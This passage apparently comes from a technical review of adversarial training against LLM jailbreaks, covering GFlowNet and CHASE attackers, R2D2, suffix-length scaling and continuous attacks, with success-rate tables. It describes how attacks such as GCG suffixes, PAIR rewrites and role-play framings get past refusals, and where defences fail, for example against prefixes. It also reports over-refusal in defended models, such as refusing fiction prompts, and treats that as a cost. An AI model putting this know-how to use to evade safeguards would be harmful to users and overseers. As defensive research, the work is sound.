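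Lee and colleagues also conclude that the copy trained on two-stage prompts resists the other reinforcement-learning attackers, but the evidence is thin. PPO + Novelty, which is rewarded for prompts unlike its earlier ones, had already scored 0% on the undefended model, and REINFORCE's single prompt failed on all six copies. Only the results for the one-stage GFlowNet support the conclusion. Its success rate fell from 11.6% to 0.7% against the copy trained on two-stage prompts, but was 11% or 12% against the other five.

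### Updating the target during the search

GFlowNet attackers can also get stuck on one type of harm. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) print six prompts from Lee and colleagues' method, all about finding out where somebody lives or is. They saw the problem when they sorted the prompts by type of harm. The usual measure of variety, the distance between sentence embeddings, did not show it because the wording differed enough.

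The remedy removes the reward for weaknesses the attacker has already found. A GFlowNet attacker trains against the target for a while, and its successful prompts go into a collection. The target then trains to refuse everything in the collection, so those prompts stop earning much reward. A new attacker starts from the original weights, without the previous one's stored prompts, and has to find different weaknesses. The variety of prompts stopped growing after five rounds. A final attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all rounds, and 1,024 of its prompts are used to fine-tune the original target. The extra training of the target added 78 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours.

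The table below gives attack success rates, averaged over four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three runs on each. Yun and colleagues instead report the share of prompts that failed. "GFlowNet" is the two-stage method. Two other attackers, a model shown five examples of harmful requests and a model fine-tuned on such requests, appear only as sources of training prompts because their attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence.

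| Target fine-tuned on prompts from | Attack: REINFORCE | Attack: PPO + Novelty | Attack: GFlowNet | Attack: Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undefended) | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Model shown five examples | 71.8% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on harmful requests | 64.8% | 48.1% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO + Novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
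| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on each generator's prompts protected well against that same generator. In this test, the attack success rate was zero after REINFORCE training and 0.4% after Active Attacks training. Someone who ran only this test might well prefer REINFORCE, but the REINFORCE-trained models still gave harmful answers to 55% of the Active Attacks prompts (last column).

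Training on REINFORCE's repetitive prompts cut the GFlowNet's success rate from 97% to 37% here, whereas it made almost no difference on Gemma-2b-it in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models and attackers, and neither explains the gap.

Yun and colleagues' abstract highlights one pair of results from a single target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Active Attacks succeeded with 31.28% of its prompts against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded with 0.07% against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts, a ratio of more than 400. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs, and 0.07% is about two prompts in three thousand, so two more successes would have halved the ratio. The direction of the difference is much more certain, because it held on average for all four targets.

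Some of that difference follows from how the method works. The first round of Active Attacks is a shorter run of the older GFlowNet method. Later rounds search for prompts that beat a target already trained on the prompts found in the first. The final collection therefore contains something like the older method's prompts, plus prompts that beat a model trained to resist them. This is a good way to build a training set, but it gives Active Attacks an advantage in the comparison because only its attackers were trained against partly defended models.

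The near-zero results in the bottom row might also be partly due to over-refusal. The prompts that Active Attacks counted as successes include a question about treating tetanus and a request for a plan to keep other people off one's own network, because the classifier flagged the answers as harmful specialist advice. A model trained to refuse such prompts will resist many attacks, but it may also refuse ordinary medical questions. The defended model scored about as well as before on six standard tests, but these covered knowledge and reasoning, not over-refusal.

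### Protection in one direction

Kwon and colleagues' method, Stable-GFlowNet, keeps the target fixed and changes the attacker's training. They blame the older method's narrowness partly on *Z*, which is hard to estimate when there are so many possible prompts. For two prompts *x*₁ and *x*₂ the unknown number cancels, leaving the loss

$$\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2 .$$

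The ideal solution to this loss is still to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. Training skips pairs whose rewards are close, because the target's answers vary at random and a small difference may be due to chance. Stable-GFlowNet also replaces the readability factor with a pass-or-fail rule that sets a prompt's reward to zero if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. This keeps out gibberish, which classifiers tend to give small random scores, without favouring the most predictable sentences.

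Kwon and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar successful prompts and counting the groups. Adding the pass-or-fail readability rule to the older method raised the count from 14 to 67, the largest single improvement. The steadier loss, which gives the new method its name, then raised it to 108, and skipping close pairs raised it to 121.

In the main experiment, each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Three attackers had almost equal success rates: 92% for ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO), 94% for the older GFlowNet and 93% for Stable-GFlowNet. But PPO's successful prompts formed only 3 groups, while the older GFlowNet's formed about 18 and Stable-GFlowNet's formed 134.

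Stable-GFlowNet's cross-attack results were as lopsided as those for Active Attacks. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.53% of the time against a model trained on the older GFlowNet's prompts. The older GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against a model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, or one prompt across three runs of 1,024 prompts each. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 0.75% of the time against that same model.

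Even the narrower training set cut Stable-GFlowNet's success rate from 93% to 23%. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the older GFlowNet's 18 or so groups of prompts, because Kwon and colleagues also put two public collections of harmful requests into every training set and did not test a model trained on those collections alone. They took nearly unchanged MMLU scores as a sign that the models were not refusing everything, but as with AdvPrompter, those scores do not measure over-refusal.

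A third training set, generated by Jailbreak-R1, complicates the case for variety. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that other researchers had trained to vary its prompts. Few of its prompts worked on this target, but those that did formed 75 groups, four times as many as the older GFlowNet's. After training on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, the model was still vulnerable to 56% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, compared with 23% after training on the older GFlowNet's. If the number of groups determined how well protection carries over, training on Jailbreak-R1's prompts should have protected the model better. The two GFlowNets started from the same small model and learned from the same classifier, so their prompts probably resemble each other, and this resemblance may have mattered more than the number of groups.

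### Different topics, different wording, different strategies

An attacker can vary its prompts in several ways, and some of them help a defender very little. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, point out that an attacker can earn a bonus for novel text by rephrasing the same trick. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 types of harm by 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells, and measure how evenly the attacker fills it:

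$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i ,$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attacks in cell *i*. An attacker that uses all the cells equally scores 1, and one that divides its attacks equally among six cells scores 0.37, however inventive its wording. DACE pays the attacker extra for attacks in rarely used cells. The attacker itself declares which cell an attack belongs to, so the measure is only as good as those declarations, which Yu and colleagues audited afterwards.

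*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, describes the same problem. Its attacker settled on a few framings, and methods that encourage more varied tokens did not make its attacks more varied. The paper suggests that the incentive has to encourage varied strategies.

*DARWIN* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that new strategies help. It trains a guard, a separate model that screens for attacks, and tests it on families of attack kept out of training. The success rate of those attacks fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200. When training continued with the pool held at 50, the rate was 49%, so further training on the old strategies would account for only a small part of the improvement. The result may not fully transfer from a guard to a target model that has learned to refuse.

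For jailbreaks, variety in framing matters most. GFlowNet attackers choose their own requests, so much of their variety is in topic, and a defender could cover many topics by collecting more harmful requests. A jailbreaker usually starts with a fixed request and looks for a way to present it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore compares the variety of an attacker's prompts for the same harmful behaviour before and after training.

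### CHASE: a rewriting attacker without templates

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker of this second kind, which rewrites a harmful request it is given. They used Hermes 4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and instructed it to produce one rewrite that preserves the intent. The instructions include no examples of jailbreaks and no hints about how to get past a refusal, so the attacker has to learn what works from its reward. "Template-free" describes only these instructions and this training. Hermes 4's original training text almost certainly included material about jailbreaks, so role-play would not have been new to it.

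The attacker learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each rewrite earns

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}, \qquad S_{\text{bypass}} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

Here *r* is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, and *I*<sub>intent</sub> rates how fully the answer meets the original request. Because the two scores are multiplied, an attacker earns nothing for getting a detailed answer by changing the request into a harmless one. If the scores were averaged, that answer would still earn half the maximum.

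The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trains in two stages on about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests. The first stage also uses GRPO, with a reward of zero for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing. This works poorly at the start because the model complies with nearly every rewrite. When every answer in a group scores zero, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. After this stage, the model refuses 48% of the rewrites.

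In the second stage, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers to each rewrite from the half-trained model and kept the best refusal. If the model never refused, another model wrote a refusal. They then fine-tuned the target on these refusals, mixed with refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Unlike GRPO, fine-tuning can teach the model a refusal it would never have produced by itself.

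They then attacked the defended model with five methods not used in its training. For comparison, they repeated the two-stage procedure with saved PAIR prompts instead of the CHASE rewrites. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 (a refusal) to 1, averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

| Attack | How it makes prompts | New search against the defended model? | Undefended | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
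|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Rewrites after each reply | Yes | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | PAIR with branching and pruning | Probably | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | Mutates and selects prompts | Probably | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | Applies persuasion techniques | Needs no search | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | Uses languages with little training data | Needs no search | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

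None of the five attacks uses gradients. The AutoDAN in this table is a genetic algorithm, not the gradient search of the same name that Paulus and colleagues compared with AdvPrompter. Markasserithodi and colleagues describe PAIR as reacting to the defended model's refusals, so its prompts were newly generated against that model. TAP and AutoDAN normally search against their target too, but the paper doesn't state that they were run separately on each defended model.

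Training on CHASE rewrites reduced the average score across all five attacks by 43%, compared with 29% for training on PAIR prompts. These averages understate the difference because the PAIR-trained model was trained on one of the attacks. On the other four, the reduction was 51% with CHASE rewrites and only 9% with PAIR prompts. The PAIR-trained model's score on TAP dropped only from 0.54 to 0.48, which is surprising because TAP is closely related to PAIR. The model seems to have learned something very specific to the saved PAIR prompts.

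The comparison shows that the source of the training prompts matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that leaving out templates helped, as Markasserithodi and colleagues claim it did. The CHASE attacker also differs from PAIR in other ways. It learned from thousands of attempts on this target, and a different model wrote its prompts. Training the same attacker with templates would have isolated the cause. The training and test requests may also overlap, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench, which supplied one of the two test sets, as a source of the attacker's training requests.

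PAIR remained the most effective attack on the CHASE-trained model. On the JailbreakBench requests, the model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training, and the model's score improved only because its harmful answers became less specific and convincing. Two more rounds of attack and defence lowered the average score over all five attacks from 0.27 to 0.12, but the model still refused fewer than half of PAIR's prompts.

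### What the training cost, and the missing gradient attack

CHASE's abstract claims no false refusals on harmless prompts. That figure comes from 100 instructions in the Alpaca dataset, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so this is another test on data from the same source as the training data. Markasserithodi and colleagues also tested the model on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and it complied with only 44%. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of the requests for definitions, but only 16% of the questions about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of the prompts set in games or stories. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of ten, dropped from 7.4 to 5.5. All these figures are from the first round, and the paper has none for the later rounds, where the protection was better.

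Markasserithodi and colleagues call this pattern a strength because many jailbreaks use fiction and role-play. Several of the attacks tested use such framings, which helps explain why the protection carried over. A model that refuses most of these framings will resist attacks it was not trained on. But it would be nearly useless to a novelist or game designer, and a set of older hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

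The only gradient attack in the paper is GCG, tested using saved suffixes from JailbreakBench that were made for other models. Their success rate against the CHASE-trained model was 0%, but the paper gives no rate for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may have resisted them as well. JailbreakBench's saved PAIR prompts also scored 0%, yet when PAIR was run directly against the CHASE-trained model, the model failed to refuse 89% of the JailbreakBench requests. The two PAIR tests used different judges, but that cannot explain much of so large a gap. The result for saved PAIR prompts was a poor guide to how well a fresh PAIR attack would do, and the result for saved GCG suffixes is no better a guide to a fresh GCG search, which Markasserithodi and colleagues did not run.

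## R2D2: training on the gradient attack itself

AdvPrompter, the GFlowNet attackers and CHASE all write readable prompts. In the reverse experiment, researchers train a model on GCG prompts, then attack it with new GCG suffixes and with readable prompts. The main obstacle is that a full GCG search takes a lot of compute and has to start again whenever the weights change.

### An early attempt with hand-written prompts

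In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues decided that training on GCG suffixes would take too much compute. They estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, which can succeed with one to five gradient computations. They trained instead on harmful prompts that people had written for an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. These prompts, each paired with a refusal, made up 20% of the training examples. Most of the rest were harmless instructions.

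The training gave almost no protection against GCG. GCG suffixes succeeded on 96% of harmful requests to a version of LLaMA-7B trained without the extra prompts, and on 96% when the training mix included those prompts from the start. They succeeded on 95% when the model had its ordinary instruction training first and then 500 steps on the mix with the extra prompts.

These results are weak evidence about training on GCG's own prompts, since none of the training prompts had a suffix. The models had also barely learned to refuse plain harmful requests, so a suffix had few refusals to overcome. They complied with 95% of these requests before the training, and with 94% and 89% after the two versions of it.

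Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher version, which pushed the model both towards a refusal and away from the dataset's harmful response. The model began to answer most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". It still repeated a single token in reply to almost everything when they cut the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, so they did not measure its robustness.

### How R2D2 works

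*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares attacks, but it also introduces a defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which reduces GCG's computation enough to make it practical for training. R2D2 keeps the attacks from earlier training steps and continues improving them, an idea borrowed from fast adversarial training for image classifiers.

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each with the agreeing opening that GCG tries to elicit. Training repeats the following steps 500 times:

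1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, starting from its saved suffix and using the model's current weights.
3. Update the weights so that the model refuses these eight prompts and still answers ordinary requests well.
4. Return the improved prompts to the pool. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, which keeps the suffixes varied.

On average, a prompt comes up once every 22 or 23 updates. The weights change only a little in that time, so the saved suffix is a much better starting point than a fresh one. GCG normally takes 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt on an A100 graphics processor, so making the run's 4,000 prompts from scratch would take eight A100s about a week. R2D2's complete training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

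R2D2 saves compute by training on a weaker attack. Without resets, each prompt would receive about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, and with resets most suffixes receive far fewer. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps for one attack, so the search against the defended model at test time is longer than any used in training.

Two of the three losses in step 3 concern the attack prompts. With *x* for the prompt and *t* for the agreeing opening, they are

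$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x).$$

The away loss makes the agreeing opening less likely, and the toward loss makes one fixed refusal sentence more likely. The third loss, which keeps the model useful, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations.

The away loss also avoids a likely cause of the collapse that Jain and colleagues saw. Their harsher version minimized the log-probability of the harmful response, and log-probability has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand reduces that loss as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in a hundred, so training keeps pushing the weights to lower the probability even when it is already tiny. The away loss is 0.69 when the opening has a probability of one half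 and only 0.001 when it has a probability of one in a thousand. Lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss, so the other two losses then dominate training.

### Results on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, using the training code of Zephyr 7B. Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base, serves as the undefended comparison because its developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the two most resistant models. In early 2024 this was the best result against GCG for any defence built into the model itself.

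The table gives success rates on all 400 text requests in HarmBench. The paper's full results differ slightly from the figures in its text.

| Attack | What it does with the request | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends it as it is | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | Adds a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts it in a hand-written template | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
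| AutoDAN (genetic) | Evolves hand-written templates | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Writes a new prompt from successful examples | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | Rewrites it after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | Rewrites it, with branching and pruning | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack tested, but only slightly for PAIR and TAP. The difference between attacks was larger on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which are single self-contained sentences. GCG failed on all 200, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%.

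Like the AdvPrompter experiment, this one has no comparison model trained on plain refusals. Zephyr complied with about two thirds of the plain requests, so some of R2D2's gain must come from learning to refuse at all. Results for Llama 2 7B Chat suggest that learning to refuse cannot explain the GCG result. That model refused nearly every plain request, yet GCG succeeded on about a third of them. Training on GCG suffixes added a resistance to GCG that Llama 2's safety training had not produced. Against PAIR and TAP, Llama 2 did far better than the R2D2 model.

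Mazeika and colleagues attribute the smaller gains against PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot to how little these attacks resemble GCG, and they suggest training on several different attacks. The results point to a more specific difference, whether the attack keeps the request's wording. Stochastic few-shot still succeeded 43.5% of the time, even though it picks its examples by how likely they make a target string, an objective much like GCG's. Human jailbreaks look nothing like GCG suffixes, yet their success rate fell by almost four fifths. They leave the request's wording intact, as GCG does, whereas the three attacks that held up best replace it.

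The result for one simpler attack does not fit this account. In this attack, a language model writes prompts in its own wording without feedback from the target, yet the attack's success rate fell from 60.0% to 7.2%. Perhaps its prompts stay close to a plain request. R2D2 seems to have the most trouble stopping an attacker who both rewords the request and learns from the target's responses.

The training reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat version of the same base model. MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

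### When a suffix makes the model safer

Oddly, the GCG attack made the R2D2 model less likely to comply. In the first two rows of the table, it complied with 14.2% of plain requests but with only 5.5% of those carrying a GCG suffix.

HarmBench's 100 contextual requests, each of which refers to an accompanying passage of text, account for about three quarters of this difference. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these requests when they had no suffix and 21% when GCG added one. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), another gradient attack that appends nonsense tokens, got no harmful answers. On the undefended Zephyr, the plain contextual requests succeeded 86% of the time, GCG 90% and UAT 77%, so a nonsense suffix alone does little to spoil the answer. The R2D2 model had apparently learned to refuse more often when a request had such a suffix.

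The training losses allow this shortcut. Every prompt in the pool ends in a GCG suffix and should be refused, while the UltraChat conversations, which train the model to answer helpfully, contain no such suffixes. A model can do well on both by refusing any prompt that ends in nonsense. Training it to answer harmless requests with similar suffixes would have penalized the shortcut.

The shortcut helps a defender who expects only GCG, but it makes GCG's success rate a poor estimate of what someone with the weights could do. An attacker who left out the suffix would get harmful answers to nearly half of the contextual requests.

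Suffixes saved from other models made R2D2 look even more robust. Mazeika and colleagues optimised suffixes on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then tried them on the R2D2 model. They never succeeded, even on the contextual requests, where the fresh search had a 21% success rate.

The paper also shows how the fresh search failed. GCG's loss fell steadily on Zephyr but stayed high on the R2D2 model, so in most cases GCG did not even make the agreeing opening likely, let alone get the model to continue with a harmful answer. The away loss trains the model to suppress that opening. A high loss can mean that hardly any suffix of this length works, or that some do but the search cannot find them.

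### Longer suffixes than in training

R2D2's results don't show how far its protection extends to other suffix attacks. An attacker can use a longer suffix than the defender trained on, which gives the search more tokens to change. Training on longer suffixes is slower. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), adversarial training of Vicuna-7B took 10 hours with 5-token suffixes, 14 hours with 20 tokens and 20 hours with 50.

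Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked each resulting model with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. They propose that the success rate depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where the two *M*s are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. For a model trained at 20 tokens, the ratio is 0.22 when the attack also uses 20 tokens and 0.55 when it uses 120. Because of the square root, a sixfold increase in the attacker's length raises the ratio only about 2.4 times. Training at 50 tokens would bring it back to 0.22 for the 120-token attack. More generally, a defender can answer a fourfold increase in attack length by doubling the training length.

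GCG's success rate rose with this ratio on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced GCG's success rate by at least 30% at every suffix length up to 120 tokens, six times the training length.

The experiments support the square root itself less firmly. The plain ratio of attack length to training length would probably also correlate with the success rate, as would any other quantity that grows with the first and shrinks with the second. Longer suffixes are also not always stronger, because each extra token enlarges the space that GCG has to search. Jain and colleagues tested a version of GCG that also tried to keep perplexity low, and found that 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and 20-token suffixes only 32%. Some of the apparent protection against long suffixes may therefore exist because GCG optimizes them poorly.

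#### What the proof assumes

The square root comes from a proof about a much simpler model, a linear transformer with a single attention layer and none of the nonlinear steps of a real transformer. Its prompt lists *N* worked examples of a regression problem, each pairing *d* numbers with a weighted sum of them. The weights are the same in every example, and the model has to infer them to predict the answer for a new case. The attacker appends *M* more examples, which stand in for the tokens of a suffix, and shifts the numbers in each by up to a fixed distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

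Fu and colleagues prove that after adversarial training the error under attack is at most

$$c_1 d + \frac{c_2 d^2}{N} + c_3 N^2 \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4},$$

where the *c*s are constants. The last term grows with the fourth power of the length ratio. If the attacker's suffix grows from 20 to 120 units while training stays at 20, this term grows 36-fold. If the training length grows with the square root of the attack length, it stays the same.

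The proof assumes that the examples follow a normal distribution, and that training starts from a particular kind of initial weights and continues for an unlimited time. Training minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss, because the exact worst case is too hard to analyse. The proof also assumes that the allowed shift grows with √*d* and that the suffix is at most a constant factor longer than the original prompt. That last assumption fits poorly with a 120-token suffix after a one-sentence request.

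Even under these assumptions, the result is only an upper limit on the error. Its first two terms do not depend on the suffix, so it does not guarantee that the error will be small. The regression problem also has no equivalent of refusing a request. The proof gives a reason to expect that training on short suffixes can help against long ones, but the evidence that it does so in chat models comes from the experiments.

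#### Other suffix attacks, and PAIR again

Fu and colleagues also tried four other suffix attacks on the GCG-trained models. The success rates of two, AmpleGCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN, fell to almost zero in most cases. This AutoDAN writes readable suffixes, so in this case training on nonsense suffixes also protected against readable ones. The results were more mixed for BEAST, which builds a suffix by sampling likely tokens and keeping the best candidates, and for GCQ, a greedy search. Their success rates followed the length ratio on only some of the models, but training still held them to 50% or less on the others.

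This training reduced PAIR's success more than R2D2 had. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, depending on the length of the training suffixes, and on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%. These models had already had chat training, whereas R2D2 started from a base model, and the chat training may have made it easier for refusals to spread to reworded requests. Longer training suffixes did not reduce PAIR's success further. On Vicuna-7B, however, they helped a great deal against DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. Its success rate fell from 76% without the defence to 39% with 5-token training suffixes, 15% with 10 tokens and zero with 20 or more.

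Fu and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing the models' responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The defended models won about half or more of the comparisons, but fewer than before the training.

### Adversarial text in other positions

An attacker can also put the adversarial tokens somewhere other than the end of the input. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* on classifiers, which they made by giving language models an output layer that chooses between two labels. One task is to decide whether an email is spam, and another is to decide which of two assistant conversations is less harmful. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct label to the wrong one. Counting successes requires no judge, and even very small models can do most of the tasks, so the comparison could cover models from 7.6 million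 to 11.6 billion parameters.

In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with 10-token GCG suffixes, added them to a growing pool, and trained on a mix of attacked and clean examples. Unlike R2D2, their method did not keep improving old suffixes, but it favoured recent and successful ones when drawing from the pool. They also strengthened the attack over time, from 8 GCG steps to 64. On several tasks, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further training took it below 5%.

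Howe and colleagues then ran new GCG searches with the adversarial tokens in other places. When the tokens went 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection. Smaller models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably protected when the tokens went at the beginning. They ran this last test with only one random seed because it takes much more compute.

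The difference may arise because these models process text from left to right, so a token can affect only what the model computes at its own position and later ones. A suffix cannot change how the model has already processed the email, so a model can learn to rely on that earlier processing and ignore what follows. Text at the beginning can affect everything after it, so the test takes a lot of compute because the model must process the whole text again for each new candidate.

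If the same holds for chat models, a defence trained on suffixes would be weak against an optimised string placed before the request. We can't infer this from the classification results, because a chat model can refuse in many ways and producing a harmful answer takes more than flipping a label. R2D2 resisted human jailbreaks, which often put a long passage before the request, but nobody had optimised those passages against it. Using GCG to search for a prefix would test this more directly.

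In the same experiments, when the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually disappear. It might also shrink if the defender could generate attacks with less compute than GCG uses, and they suggest searching for perturbations in the model's internal representations instead of tokens.

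## Training against perturbations inside the model: continuous, latent and mixed methods

GCG needs so much compute because it tests hundreds of token swaps at every step. During training, a defender can avoid these tests by changing the tokens' embeddings directly, in small steps that follow the gradient. But the perturbed embeddings usually don't match any text that someone could type, so it is less obvious why training on them should protect against text attacks.

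### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request, it looks for a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a chosen harmful answer *ŷ* more likely. The search repeats this step ten times:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log p(\hat y \mid x + \delta^{t})\big).$$

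Here *x* is the request as embeddings, α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction in which to move each number. Each token's embedding must stay within a radius ε of its original value. For the three models with 7 billion parameters, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The attack alters the embeddings of the request's own tokens, which GCG leaves unchanged, and adds no suffix.

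CAT's ten attack steps take 20 passes through the model, ten forward and ten backward, compared with 2,570 for the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs about 700 times as many passes as CAT over a whole training run. They assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, based on R2D2's public code. With the 500 updates of eight prompts that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the ratio would be about 44. The saving in processor time is smaller still, about tenfold. R2D2 took 128 A100-hours, while CAT took about 13 when Dékány and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model of the same size in *MixAT*. GCG's candidates can run in parallel in large batches, which probably explains much of the difference between the savings in passes and in time.

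The training step then has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\tfrac12 \log p(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac12 \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}} .$$

The toward and away losses have the same purpose as in R2D2, with "Sorry, I can't do that" as the fixed refusal *y*. The usefulness loss again trains the model on UltraChat conversations, seven for every harmful request. The away loss has no lower limit, unlike R2D2's. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's bounded version but could not find a model that was both robust and useful, so they kept the unbounded loss and cut its gradient to a thousandth of its size once the loss passed a threshold.

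Their variant CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, with the original model, *p*<sub>0</sub>, which sees the request without the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)} .$$

With β at 0.25, the loss is zero when *h* equals 2, which means that the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again when *h* exceeds 2, so it does little to push the model towards refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues later extended both CAT and CAPO by giving more weight to the adversarial examples on which the model does worst.

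### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the defended models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN here means the genetic algorithm. The last column gives the share of 40 simple harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
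| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.1 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.4 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.7 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.3 | 100% |
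| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.5 | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.3 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 95% |

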